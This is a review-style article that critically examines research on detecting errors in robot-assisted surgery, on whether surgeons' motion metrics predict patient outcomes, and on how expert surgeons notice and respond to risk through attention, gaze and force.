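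Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, trained networks on pairs of windows to get more training examples from the small dataset, since 100 windows make 4,950 pairs. Their Siamese network runs the two windows through identical networks and estimates whether one is normal and the other erroneous. To classify a new window, the network compares it with every normal window in the training data and takes a majority vote.

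The best version, trained separately for each gesture on both exercises, had a reported overall F1 of 0.95. That equals the score for pulling the suture, the highest of the five gestures tested. The other four scored between 0.87 and 0.93, and an average weighted by the number of errors would be about 0.92. Li and colleagues also gave the network the correct gesture each time. They acknowledge that a real system would first have to recognize the gesture, and could send the window to the wrong detector.

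### Adding video and text

The motion-only approach's F1 fell to 0.70 when other researchers reran it without giving the network the gesture label. *Think Step by Step* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the approach with video networks on the same windows. The paper's own system also used written descriptions of the gestures, which helped the network connect its input to a surgical action, and scored 0.746.

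Even that F1 score is close to what a detector could get by always raising the alarm. F1 is a poor measure when most windows contain an error, and about 59% did, based on the window counts that Shao and colleagues publish. Averaged over the five test rounds, constant alarms would score about 0.73, better than the motion-only network. The networks had still learned something, because the motion-only network was correct for 65% of windows and Shao and colleagues' system for 70%, compared with 57% for constant alarms.

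Roodabeh and colleagues combined all three kinds of input. Their text prompts described both the gesture and its possible errors, such as a surgeon pushing the needle but making multiple attempts. The table shows how much each input added on JIGSAWS. The last row is only approximate for this comparison because it comes from Shao and colleagues' counts, which also include procedural errors.

| Input | F1 | Accuracy |
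|---|---|---|
| Motion only (Siamese network) | 0.700 | 65.0% |
| Images only | 0.719 | 65.8% |
| Images and text | 0.745 | 69.2% |
| Images, text and motion | 0.760 | 71.7% |
| Always "error" | about 0.73 | about 57% |

Adding motion data probably helps a little when a network already has video. In one comparison, it raised F1 by 0.015, but scores varied by about 0.045 between test rounds, so that result alone is weak evidence. Roodabeh and colleagues tried five sets of text prompts, and motion improved F1 with four of them and made no difference with the fifth. The gain was never more than 0.02.

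All of the JIGSAWS scores above come from leave-one-supertrial-out testing, which does not test on unfamiliar surgeons. Roodabeh and colleagues give leave-one-user-out results in an appendix. An expert's personal habits can look like errors, so the stricter test on unfamiliar surgeons matters at least as much for errors as for skill scores.

For *SEDMamba*, Xu, Sirajudeen and colleagues (2024) had two surgeons label 48 videos of suturing during prostate removals, frame by frame. The surgeons marked the start and end of each error directly, because errors in real surgery often continue from one gesture into the next. They found 2,507 errors, covering about a third of all frames. The most common were poor instrument control (686) and multiple attempts (510). There were also 113 cases of tissue damage, including failure to hold the tissue steady, and 65 of excessive force.

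The videos come without motion data, so Xu and colleagues trained a video-only detector on 40 of them and tested it on the other eight. Its AUC was 0.71 for single frames but only 0.59 when each error or normal stretch was scored as a whole. The detector sometimes raised false alarms when blood covered the instruments or light glared off them. Motion data might help then, since blood on an instrument doesn't affect the robot's joint sensors, but that can't be tested on this dataset.

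Roodabeh and colleagues reported a much higher F1 on the same videos, 0.746 against 0.640 for Xu and colleagues' system. The 0.746 is difficult to reconcile with the 62.3% accuracy that Roodabeh and colleagues also reported. They estimate that 40% of windows contain an error. If that holds for the test videos, a detector with 62.3% accuracy could reach an F1 of at most 0.68.

Another approach avoids training on labeled errors. *CARES* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that examine the timing, spatial layout and procedure in a surgical video. Roodabeh and colleagues read its results as evidence that general vision-language models do fairly poorly alone, but can compete with trained detectors when given surgical knowledge.

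### Near misses and rater agreement

Boal and colleagues used OCHRA, which is more detailed than the JIGSAWS rubric and classifies each error by what went wrong, how, and with what result. The seven senior surgeons who took part had done a median of 300 robotic operations. Raters marked 1,540 errors in the 30 videos, of which 1,002 were instrument clashes or needles out of view. The researchers excluded these from their main analysis because they were numerous and unlikely to do harm.

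Of the 538 errors that remained, 279 were near misses (errors with no consequence on that occasion), 256 had minor consequences and three had major ones. According to *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, near misses still make a bad result more likely. They are also far more common than serious harm, which makes them attractive as training data. Operations with more near misses also tended to have more minor errors, with a correlation of 0.82.

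The link from near misses to major errors is less certain. Boal and colleagues report 93 near misses for each major error, but their data include only three major errors, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 450.

Labeling this many events is slow and subjective. The median video took 345 minutes to annotate. Boal and colleagues had two trained raters independently mark 11 of the videos, then measured the share of all marked errors that both raters agreed on. The median agreement was 35%. It rose to 90% after calibration sessions, in which the raters discussed where to set the thresholds.

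Both figures refer to the same 11 videos. The raters reached the second by resolving their differences, so it doesn't measure how well they would agree on a new operation. Most disagreements arose because one rater missed an error, but others were matters of judgment. For example, if a surgeon pulls tissue to the ideal tension for cutting and it bleeds slightly, one rater might record a minor error and another might not.

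The prostatectomy labels looked more reliable, with a correlation of 0.87 between the number of errors each of the two surgeons found in a video. This correlation doesn't measure whether they marked the same errors, so both surgeons could count 46 errors in a video and have none in common.

Missed errors affect detectors too. If a detector correctly flags a mistake that the rater overlooked, that counts as a false alarm in testing. If an overlooked mistake is in the training data, the detector learns to treat it as normal. Boal and colleagues recommend more than one rater per video for this reason.

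### Three major errors and ten complications

In a study by Boal and colleagues, ten of the 30 patients had a complication within 30 days. The study found a statistically significant association between major errors and complications (p = 0.031). No operation had more than one major error, so this result depends on three patients.

The researchers used regression models, but a simpler calculation shows that the result depends on a single patient. If major errors had nothing to do with complications, the chance that all three of these patients would be among the ten with complications is 10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28, or about 0.03. That is close to the published value, which suggests that all three did have complications. If only two of them had, the chance of a result at least that strong would be 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

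Boal and colleagues also tested several ways of counting errors against several outcomes, and each additional test made it more likely that some p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. It would be surprising if major errors were harmless, but this study adds little evidence either way, and it is equally weak evidence that minor errors don't matter. Boal and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, and cite a laparoscopic study of 176 cases by Curtis and colleagues that did find links between errors and outcomes.

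### Which errors motion data could show

Of the 545 errors coded in this study, raters classed 43.7% as a step done in the wrong direction, orientation or position, and 36.5% as one done with too much force, speed, depth or similar. A robot's log contains direction, position and speed, so it could help identify such errors. But whether a position is wrong usually depends on where it is relative to the patient's tissue, which the log doesn't describe.

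Boal and colleagues annotated only video, so their study can't show which of these errors a motion-based detector would catch. The table groups the more specific error types by the information a detector would need.

| What the error depends on | Examples | Errors | Could motion data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and camera | Clashes, overshooting, instrument out of view | 111 (20%) | Often, if the log includes the camera's position |
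| Force | Too much or too little tension, too much blunt force | 70 (13%) | Only indirectly, without a force sensor |
| Cutting or sealing with electrical energy | Wrong use, wrong amount | 58 (11%) | Pedal records show when, but not whether it was appropriate |
| Anatomy | Bad grasp of a structure, wrong tissue plane, wrong direction of dissection | 178 (33%) | Usually not directly |

The remaining quarter includes poor views, misplaced clips and unsuitable instruments. The boundaries are rough. For example, an overshoot might show up as a sudden reversal, but a reversal can also be deliberate. Omitted steps are a separate problem because a detector would have to recognize each step and determine which ones the particular operation required.

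Working in the wrong tissue plane, which accounted for 78 of the errors, is perhaps the hardest error to detect from motion data. In rectal cancer surgery, the surgeon tries to follow a natural boundary around the rectum and its surrounding tissue. Straying inward can leave cancer behind, and straying outward can injure the pelvic nerves. Suppose a surgeon makes two cuts of the same length and speed, one along the boundary and the other two millimeters too deep. A score based on smoothness would rate them equally. The log would show slightly different positions, but the boundary varies between patients and shifts as the surgeon pulls on the tissue, so the coordinates alone don't show which cut was wrong.

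A detector might instead pick up the surgeon's reaction to an error. Surgeons corrected 298 of the 545 errors within the same part of the task, and a correction could appear in the motion data as an abrupt stop or a return to an earlier position. This would identify the error only after it had happened, but could still be useful for review or training. In roughly a third of cases, the surgeon carried on without interruption. If the surgeon hasn't noticed that the plane is wrong, there may be no hesitation or correction to detect.

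## Whether motion measures predict patient outcomes in real operations

Hospital recordings let researchers compare a surgeon's movements with what later happened to the patient. The best results so far come from prostate surgery, where motion measures predict with modest accuracy how soon patients regain bladder control. Serious complications are so rare in these studies that researchers can learn little from them about whether a way of moving is safe.

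### Predicting bladder control after prostate surgery

After removing the prostate, the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the body, forming a join called the vesicourethral anastomosis. Many patients leak urine for months afterwards, so the return of bladder control, or continence, varies enough between patients to study in a group of about a hundred.

Andrew Hung's group at the University of Southern California did much of the early work with da Vinci recordings. Their "automated performance metrics" included the instruments' speed, path length, idle time and wrist rotation, along with events such as clutch presses and camera movements. Hung, Chen and colleagues (2018) used metrics like these from 78 operations to predict whether a patient would stay in the hospital for more than two days. Their program was right 85% of the time, according to UroToday's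 *The Quantified Surgeon* (2021), a report on a talk by Hung. How good that is depends on how many patients went home within two days, because if 85% did, always predicting a short stay would do equally well.

Hung, Chen and colleagues (2019) then studied continence in *A deep-learning model using automated performance metrics and clinical features*. They followed 100 patients, 79 of whom regained continence after a median of 126 days. The model used 41 metrics for each of 12 steps of the operation, plus 16 facts about the patient and the cancer, for a total of 508 numbers per patient.

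They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs where the model correctly predicts who recovers first. For example, if one patient regained control after 60 days and another after 150, the model gets the pair right if it predicted an earlier recovery for the first patient. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. This model scored 0.6, and its predicted recovery times were off by an average of 86 days.

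In a second analysis in the same paper, the researchers ranked eight surgeons on the five metrics that contributed most to the model's predictions, then compared outcomes in an earlier group of their patients. Among patients of the top four surgeons, 47.5% were continent at three months, compared with 36.7% for the bottom four. At six months the figures were 68.3% and 59.2%.

Using different patients ruled out the possibility that one difficult operation both disrupted the surgeon's movements and delayed the recovery being counted. But the surgeons were the same, and the model had favored these five metrics because they were associated with good recoveries among these surgeons' recent patients. The metrics may therefore partly have identified surgeons whose patients recovered well for other reasons, such as being healthier.

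*Surgeon Automated Performance Metrics as Predictors of Early Urinary Continence Recovery* (Hung, Ma and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of the group's continence studies, covering 193 operations by 20 surgeons at two hospitals, in Los Angeles and Gronau, Germany. Its model used 440 motion and event metrics and 14 clinical facts to predict continence, with an AUC of 0.74 at three months and 0.67 at six. At three months, the model tended to do better with both kinds of data than with either alone, but the differences were not statistically significant.

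In both continence studies, the model's top-ranked features were all motion or event metrics. These metrics far outnumbered the clinical facts, so the rankings are weak evidence that the surgeon matters more than the patient. Ten features drawn at random from the 2019 list would include no clinical facts about 72% of the time. For the top 20 in the 2021 study, the chance is about 53%.

The 2021 model may also have learned to tell the two hospitals apart. Surgeons performed a posterior reconstruction, a supporting row of stitches behind the join, in 78% of operations in Los Angeles and 18% in Gronau. Surgeons introduced this step partly to speed up recovery, yet 41% of the patients who were continent at three months had received it, compared with 71% of those who were not. Hung and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that differences in practice between the hospitals may explain it.

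By a rough calculation, if the reconstruction made no difference within either hospital, the published counts would imply that about 87% of the German patients and 36% of the American patients were continent at three months. A model that recognized only the hospital would then have an AUC of about 0.75, as good as the one reported. The reconstruction could have some effect of its own, but the researchers split their data by patient, so both hospitals, and usually the same surgeons, appeared in training and testing. Testing each hospital's patients with a model trained only on the other's would have shown whether the predictions depended on recognizing the hospital.

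Human judgments of the same operations seem to predict recovery better than motion metrics do. In the later work that UroToday describes, motion metrics predicted continence with an AUC of about 0.6, even when the researchers broke the suturing into smaller parts. Ratings of technical skill, which covered needle handling and damage to tissue, raised the AUC to about 0.7, and adding patient factors raised it to about 0.8.

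How the surgeon handles a particular structure also matters. *Surgical Performance Metrics for 1-Year Patient-Reported Outcomes After Radical Prostatectomy* (Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed video of 157 operations by 28 surgeons at five hospitals. Raters labeled almost 81,000 gestures in the step where the surgeon separates the prostate from the nerves that control erections. A year later, 53 patients had recovered erectile function. In their operations, surgeons had peeled and pushed more, grabbed the nerve bundle less and applied less electrical energy to it than in the other operations. After adjustment for other factors, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of peeling and pushing was associated with 1.66 times the odds of recovery. That is the difference between a 34% chance of recovery and a chance of about 46%.

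A motion log records an instrument closing and moving sideways, but not whether it was holding the nerve bundle. Nerves that separate easily from the prostate are also easier to peel and probably easier to preserve, so the association may not be entirely due to technique.

### Identifying experts from hand positions

Of these hospital studies, Ueki and colleagues' 2026 study of the Hinotori robot has the most thorough test on unseen surgeons. It used much simpler data than Hung's group did, logging hand positions once a second while the surgeon made the join. Of 132 consecutive prostate removals at Kobe University Hospital, 98 had complete recordings. The other 34 did not because of network faults and other technical problems.

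An "expert" in this study was a surgeon with Japan's certificate for supervising others in robotic urology, which requires at least 40 robotic operations, a publication or conference talk, and a training seminar. Experts performed 68 of the operations and other surgeons performed 30. Both groups averaged more than 20 years of surgical experience, so the comparison was between two groups of experienced surgeons.

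Experts took 45.5 minutes on average to make the join, compared with 67.8 for the others. Their left-hand speed peaked slightly more often, at 0.087 times a second compared with 0.079 for the others. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 240 peaks per join for the experts and 320 for the others. The experts seem to have made fewer movements in total, with less time between them.

The program that used all 25 motion measures did well only when its training data included other cases by the same surgeon. Ueki and colleagues then tried simpler models. The three-measure versions used left-hand peak density (peaks per second), variation in right-hand speed, and the time taken to make the join. The table shows their AUCs on surgeons left out of the training data, either one at a time or as a group.

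| Measures used | One surgeon left out | Group left out |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 (random forest) | 0.571 | |
| Three (random forest) | 0.788 | 0.877 |
| Three (logistic regression) | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Left-hand peak density | 0.869 | |
| Left-hand peak density, adjusted for time | 0.771 | |
| Left-hand peak density and time | 0.885 | |

The 25-measure model may have done badly not only because it learned individual habits, but also because leaving out one surgeon removed more than half of its examples of non-expert motion. That surgeon performed 16 of the 30 non-expert operations.

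The better scores of the simpler models also need a caveat, because the held-out surgeons' cases had influenced the choice of measures. The three measures were the top three in an importance ranking based on all the surgeons' cases, including those later held out for testing. Ueki and colleagues refitted the models and rescaled the measures for each test, but they don't describe repeating the ranking.

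Ueki and colleagues regard the single-measure result as the most resistant to this kind of leakage, because one number can't encode a complicated personal style. But with only 16 surgeons, the best of 25 measures can still score well by chance. Suppose eight surgeons were experts and eight were not, and each moved in exactly the same way every time. The AUC of a useless measure would then typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.15, and the best of 25 unrelated useless measures would often reach about 0.8.

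The actual risk is smaller, because the measures overlap and surgeons vary from case to case. Peak density also differed strongly between the groups and remained informative after adjustment for time. So some of the signal is probably real, but 0.87 is likely too high for a new group of surgeons. A fair test would repeat the ranking without each held-out surgeon, or apply the chosen measures to another hospital's data.

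Another hospital might also use a different robot. Ueki and colleagues hope their measures will work across platforms because every surgical robot has to track positions, but they tested only the Hinotori. Their suggested benchmark of 0.082 peaks per second comes from readings taken once a second. A log with 30 readings a second would include brief peaks that the Hinotori log misses, so the benchmark would need adjusting.

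Even experts may need time to adjust to a new machine. One of the certified surgeons was making the join 26% faster by the end of an 18-case series on the Hinotori, while another worked at a steady pace from the first case. The first surgeon's two hands also came to speed up and slow down together more closely, which Ueki and colleagues count as an improvement. In the study as a whole, however, the experts' hands moved together less closely than those of the other surgeons.

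### Five leaks and a claim about safety

Recognizing experts by their movements is useful for safety only if those movements go with better results for patients. The Kobe study has much less evidence on this link. The join leaked in four of the experts' 68 patients (5.9%) and in one of the other surgeons' 30 patients (3.3%). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 14% for the experts and from 0.1% to 17% for the others, so the experts' true leak rate could be several times higher or several times lower than the other surgeons' rate.

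Ueki and colleagues found large differences in motion between operations with and without a leak, in an analysis they call exploratory. The gap in average left-hand speed, for example, was about two standard deviations. But these differences rest on five patients, and if two or three of them had the same surgeon, the comparison would partly describe that surgeon's habits. The published table gives the size of each difference but doesn't show whether the hands moved faster or slower in the leak cases.

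More of the experts' patients were continent at three months (46% against 23%, p = 0.058), but by six months the rates were similar (59% and 53%). Left-hand peak density, the best single sign of an expert, differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between patients who had and had not regained continence at three months, and by 0.14 at six months. A measure can therefore identify certified surgeons well but be nearly useless for predicting whether their patients regain continence.

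The links with blood loss were weak. Path length correlated with blood loss at 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation between patients. After adjustment for the time taken, two of the 14 measures tested had statistically significant correlations of about 0.20, or 4% of the variation each. With that many tests, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

These movements also probably didn't cause much of the bleeding, because the surgeon joins the bladder and urethra after removing the prostate, when much of the blood loss has already happened. Heavy bleeding may instead have affected the motion by obscuring the surgeon's view during the sewing.

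Ueki and colleagues nonetheless write that the experts' shorter operations, without more complications, indicate that "efficiency does not compromise safety". The study recorded five leaks, too few to have detected a moderate increase in risk. It also compared surgeons by certification rather than by speed. Experts may work quickly because they can tell which parts of the join are safe to do quickly. A surgeon who copied their pace without that judgment might cause more leaks, which the study did not test.

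### Indicators that the manufacturer computes

Intuitive has its own motion measures, called objective performance indicators, which are much like Hung's metrics. The company calculates them for each step of an operation from the robot's recordings. Recent studies have used them in operations on organs other than the prostate.

*Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass* (Li, AbuHasan and colleagues, 2025) compared two senior surgeons with six trainees in 31 weight-loss operations. It reports differences between the groups in three of eight steps, although its results also show a difference in a fourth, the division of the mesentery (the tissue that carries the bowel's blood supply). Which group moved faster could depend on the step. The senior surgeons moved the left-hand instrument faster than the trainees while dissecting (3.74 against 3.25 cm per second)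 but slower while making the new stomach pouch (3.91 against 4.52).

Other differences may have had little to do with skill. While sewing the bowel connection by hand, the senior surgeons were active 73% of the time and the trainees 41%. Two people shared the operation from separate consoles, and the senior surgeon would normally decide who took control, so activity partly reflects how much the supervisor let the trainee do. The study made dozens of comparisons without a stated correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not test whether any indicator predicted patient outcomes.

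*Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy* (Liu, Shields and colleagues, 2025) followed one surgeon through 33 robotic gallbladder removals. The surgeon had already done more than 1,000 with hand-held instruments. Over the series, the robot's arms spent less time moving while the surgeon clipped and cut the duct that drains the gallbladder, and the camera moved faster in several steps.

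Liu and colleagues also looked for the point at which the surgeon became proficient, using a running total of how far each operation was above or below a target. The total rises while results are worse than the target and falls once they are better. Of the 15 measures of duration and idle time they analyzed this way, only idle time during the clipping step showed a learning curve, with the total turning down at the 22nd operation studied. This idle time also depends on how quickly the bedside assistant changes instruments. Neither the total length of surgery nor the length of hospital stay changed detectably over the series.

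*Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) found that patients lost slightly more blood when trainees did more of the operation, as measured by the distance the instruments moved (p = 0.036) or by active time (p = 0.047). The study calculated trainees' share of the work from recordings of 59 operations. Senior trainees accounted for 15% of the distance, and junior trainees for almost none.

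The effect of trainee participation on blood loss was almost certainly smaller than Guo and colleagues state. They report an increase of 2 to 3 mL for each 1% of the operation that a trainee performed. At that rate, a senior trainee's average share would add 30 to 45 mL, but the average blood loss in the whole study was 32.5 mL. The reported p-values and the spread of the data fit an increase of around 3 mL for every 10 percentage points. Blood loss is also an estimate, and Guo and colleagues suggest that surgeons may record a higher figure when a trainee has taken part.

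Intuitive was closely involved in all of this research. It calculated the indicators for the bypass study, supplied the annotators for the gallbladder study and provided the proprietary algorithms for the lung study. Its employees co-wrote all three papers. It also gave Hung and colleagues a research grant for their 2021 study, and an employee decrypted the recordings and processed the metrics. In the gallbladder study, authors from the university did the statistics. Other researchers can't fully check an indicator without the raw recordings and the method for calculating it, though company involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

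Intuitive's staff have studied the error that arises when people disagree about where a step begins and ends. In *Validation of expected objective performance indicators in surgical data analysis*, Li, Kamabattula and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shifted the boundaries of each step at random in 1,016 operations of seven types. The shifts had a standard deviation of two seconds, matching the spread the researchers had found among trained annotators. The average bias in an indicator was at most 6% for every type of operation, and weighting each moment by the probability that it belonged to the step reduced the bias further.

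Disagreement over step boundaries is therefore a fairly small problem for the steps the researchers studied. But they left out the 64% of steps that occurred more than once in an operation, and those boundaries may be harder to place. A benchmark from one procedure also can't simply be applied to another. In their data, the instruments traveled an average of 4.6 meters per step in gallbladder removals and 20.3 meters in abdominal wall hernia repairs.

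### Hard cases, easy cases and rescues

Every study in this section observed operations as they happened, so the surgeon, the patient and the supervision varied together. This makes it hard to tell why a kind of motion is associated with a good or bad outcome.

The patient affects how the surgeon moves. In the 2021 study by Hung and colleagues, surgeons used electrical energy more often near the nerves when the prostate was large (a correlation of 0.40). Patients with large prostates were also less likely to be continent at three months. Frequent use of energy could therefore predict a slow recovery even if it did no harm. When the researchers adjusted for clinical factors, the links between their top 20 metrics and continence typically shrank by about 13%, and the number of statistically significant links fell from 14 to 11.

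The 11 measures still associated with continence after adjustment are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from the top 20 that the model had selected for predicting continence in largely the same patients. The adjustment also covers only what the researchers measured. Hung and colleagues name several missing factors, including the length of the part of the urethra that helps hold back urine.

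Experts may also get the harder cases, which can make them look worse than they are. Suppose an expert's patients have a leak after 2% of easy operations and 8% of hard ones, while another surgeon's patients have one after 3% and 12%. The expert is safer in both kinds of operation. But if 80% of the expert's cases are hard, compared with 20% of the other surgeon's, the expert's overall leak rate will be 6.8% and the other surgeon's will be 4.8%.

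Something like this could have happened in Kobe, where 41% of the experts' patients had high-risk cancer, compared with 23% of the others'. The experts' patients were also more likely to have had earlier abdominal surgery (28% against 17%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and Ueki and colleagues take this as confirmation that technique, rather than case difficulty, explains the differences in outcome. But with only 30 patients in one group, a test can easily miss an imbalance that matters.

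Difficulty can also change over a surgeon's career. In *Decoding surgical proficiency and complexity*, Shin, Fanta and colleagues (2025) analyzed 468 hernia repairs by one surgeon working with trainees over almost ten years. The surgeon's indicators varied widely at first and stabilized within about ten months, while the harder hernias mostly came later. The simplest explanation is that growing skill made up for growing difficulty. In the gallbladder series, the surgeon used the clutch more in later operations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could reflect better technique or harder cases, because the patients with acute disease in the last third of the series were heavier.

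Shin and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether motion data can measure the difficulty of a case well enough to adjust for it. A program that used Intuitive's indicators to classify hernias as minor, moderate or major had an F1 of 0.58. One that used clinical facts scored 0.85, although it had an advantage because surgeons define the three classes partly by hernia size and the patient's other illnesses. Adding the indicators to the clinical facts raised the score only to 0.87. Intuitive's foundation funded the study, and company employees helped write it.

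Supervision also hides risk. A trainee freeing the artery to the lung may pull a little too hard, but the senior surgeon takes over from the second console and the patient does well. If a researcher labels the whole operation "no complication", a program trained on that label will learn to classify the trainee's last movements as safe.

Senior surgeons also limit what trainees attempt. In Guo and colleagues' study, the senior trainees did 39% of the work, measured by distance, when dividing a ligament below the lung, but only 10% when dissecting the pulmonary artery. A small difference in blood loss under these conditions doesn't show how safe the trainees would have been unsupervised.

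### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would record the difficulty of each case before the operation, using measures such as scans and cancer stage. It would also log who controlled each instrument at every moment, and when and why a supervisor took over. Researchers could then analyze rescues by supervisors as separate events, much as the error studies count near misses.

The choice of surgeon would also need to depend less on the patient. Giving novices the most dangerous cases would be unethical, but a hospital could randomly assign suitable patients among surgeons qualified to treat them. If each surgeon then operated on a similar mix of easy and hard cases, differences in outcome would depend more on the surgeons. Choosing the motion measures in one group of hospitals and testing them in others would prevent the kind of leakage that affects the Kobe results. Including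 several robots would test whether the measures depend on the machine.

Even randomly assigning patients to surgeons would not show that moving differently makes an operation safer, because surgeons who move efficiently may also have better judgment. Testing whether the motion itself matters would require a trial in which some surgeons, chosen at random, received training to change how they move. Ueki and colleagues recommend trials of this kind.

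Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of patients normally have a leak, about the rate in Kobe, ruling out an increase of 2.5 percentage points from faster operating would take about 940 patients in each group, with the usual 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate. The real number would be higher because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results.

Laboratory models can answer part of the question without endangering patients. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Lazar and colleagues in which 46 trainees operated on lung tissue outside the body, with fluid flowing through the vessels. In 24% of procedures, bleeding interrupted the operation or needed pressure or repair, and certain motion indicators were associated with this bleeding. At that rate, a study can collect dozens of harmful events, and the researchers can give every surgeon much the same task. Such a study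 can't show whether a patient would have recovered.

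## How expert surgeons notice and respond to risk

Researchers have interviewed surgeons, watched them operate, tracked their eyes and measured how hard they press and pull to learn what they notice before a dangerous step. Outcome records can't show this. The results suggest that an expert's caution is often a change in attention, which may have little or no effect on hand movement.

### Slowing down when you should

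Experts do much of their work automatically, but they have to switch to a more effortful state when something needs thought. Moulton and Regehr (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, studied this switch, which they call "slowing down when you should". Their team interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties for an hour each, and spent 147 hours watching five surgeons perform 29 operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. They looked for recurring themes in the transcripts and field notes, and collected data until no new themes appeared.

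*The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* (Groenier, Christoph and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the group's framework as including both planned and unplanned triggers for slowing down. A surgeon might decide before the operation to slow down at a particular step, such as dividing a large blood vessel. Unplanned slowing is a response to a surprise, such as unusual anatomy or sudden bleeding.

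Moulton and Regehr found four forms of slowing down. The table's descriptions draw on Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010), a summary of the study for hospital staff. The last column is an inference about what a robot's log of hand positions would contain.

| Form | What the surgeon does | Likely effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halts to make sure the team is ready, look at scans or ask a colleague | A pause, with no reason attached |
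| Removing distractions | Asks for quiet | Little or none |
| Focusing more intently | Drops out of a conversation or stops teaching for a while | Little or none |
| Fine-tuning | Attends to a minor problem while carrying on | Perhaps a small change in speed |

The name "slowing down" is therefore misleading. Patient Safety Solutions points out that the surgeon's hands may keep moving at about the same pace. The outward signs can be slight; one surgeon, for example, mentioned sweating a little.

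The study also describes "drifting", in which a surgeon stays in automatic mode when the situation needs more attention, and makes an error or nearly does. In a motion log, drifting might look like fluent, confident work until the error happens. But drifting is hard to identify fairly, because a surgeon who has just made a mistake may remember being less attentive than they were. Most of the surgeons also objected to the idea of ever working on autopilot, and said they were always monitoring the situation in the background.

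These interviews and observations describe in detail how respected surgeons think about risk. They don't show that slowing down prevents injuries, or that it distinguishes these surgeons from others. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment and had no comparison group.

Groenier and colleagues' study shows how difficult it is to identify these moments of slowing down from outside. They observed five radiologists' ultrasound appointments and interviewed the radiologists before and after. They counted a moment only if the observer noticed it and the radiologist confirmed it. They found such moments in 13 of 41 appointments, all triggered by something unexpected. Radiologists who slowed down to check an unlikely diagnosis paused and asked the patient more questions, while those who slowed down to concentrate on an unclear image asked fewer and sometimes pressed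 the probe harder. Four of the five radiologists were still in training, so the study is evidence about the method more than about experts.

### Where surgeons look

Eye tracking can show some changes in attention that a motion log misses. *Expert surgeon's quiet eye and slowing down* (2014) recorded surgeons' eye and hand movements as they removed the thyroid gland. The main hazard in this operation is injury to the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the vocal cords and runs close behind the gland. Three highly experienced surgeons and seven less experienced ones operated on cadavers, according to the University of Calgary (2014).

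The researchers measured the "quiet eye", which Alberta Health Services' *Elite athletes' 'Quiet Eye' may enhance surgical education* defines as the final steady look at the nerve before cutting. The highly experienced surgeons looked longer than the less experienced ones at both the nerve and the ligament beside it, which holds the thyroid to the windpipe. Reviewers who didn't know who was operating also rated the highly experienced surgeons higher. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how long their hand movements or the whole operation took.

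The paper concludes that the experienced surgeons slowed down mentally more than the others did. That fits Moulton and Regehr's account, but ten surgeons are too few to rule out a moderate difference in hand movement. A long look also shows only where the eyes were pointing, so the surgeon may have been judging the risk to the nerve or just making sure it was the nerve.

A second experiment compared novices and surgeons who performed a task about equally well. In *Developing Expert Gaze Pattern in Laparoscopic Surgery Requires More than Behavioral Training*, Liu, Donaldson and colleagues (2021) trained five novices to move small objects between pegs with surgical instruments. After almost three hours of practice, the novices had cut their time from 11.1 to 5.2 seconds per object. Three surgeons took 4.4 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

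The surgeons and the trained novices still looked at different things. The surgeons spent 22.5% of their looking time on the peg where the object was going, compared with 9.3% for the novices, who mostly watched the object they were moving. The two groups would have scored about the same on time and dropped objects, so a score based on those measures would not have shown the surgeons' habit of looking ahead. The task involved no danger, however, so the result is about anticipation in general.

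In *Gaze Characteristics Using a Three-Dimensional Heads-Up Display During Cataract Surgery*, the expert eye surgeons had shorter fixations than the novices. They moved their gaze rapidly between the instrument tip and the surrounding tissue, while the novices mostly watched the tip. Experts in both this study and the thyroid study paid attention to the tissue at risk, with many short fixations here and a long one in the thyroid study. A program that measured only the length of each fixation would get contradictory results from the two studies.

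### How hard surgeons press and pull

Force is more directly connected to injury than gaze is, since pulling too hard can tear tissue. In *Tool-tissue forces in surgery*, Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies that measured force. They report that novices used 22.7% more force than experts, averaged over seven comparisons that ranged from 0 to 62%. But they calculated each difference in their table as a share of the novices' force, so the 22.7% is how much less force experts used than novices. As a share of the experts' force, the difference in the table works out to roughly 44% more for novices.

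The difference in force between experts and novices can also depend on the hand. In one study in the review, both groups grasped tissue with the same median force in their dominant hand, 3.5 newtons (N). With the other hand, novices used 3.8 N and experts used 2.8 N.

Some force measurements combine the force on the tissue with the force of the surgeon's grip. *A Sensorised Surgical Glove to Analyze Forces During Neurosurgery* tested six experts and six novices as they dissected grapes, a delicate task. The median force was 2.14 N for experts and 7.15 N for novices. But the glove's sensors sit between the hand and the instrument, so they also pick up grip. In one calibration, 3.00 N at the tissue corresponded to 8.37 N at the glove. Some of the gap may therefore come from novices holding their instruments more tightly.

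Sometimes the right response is to use more force. Experts used twice as much force as surgeons with intermediate experience when removing screws and implants from bone, perhaps because they knew how much the job required. An expert's skill therefore includes knowing how much force a particular tissue can take and how much the step needs. Few of the studies that Golahmadi and colleagues reviewed examined whether excessive force led to complications.

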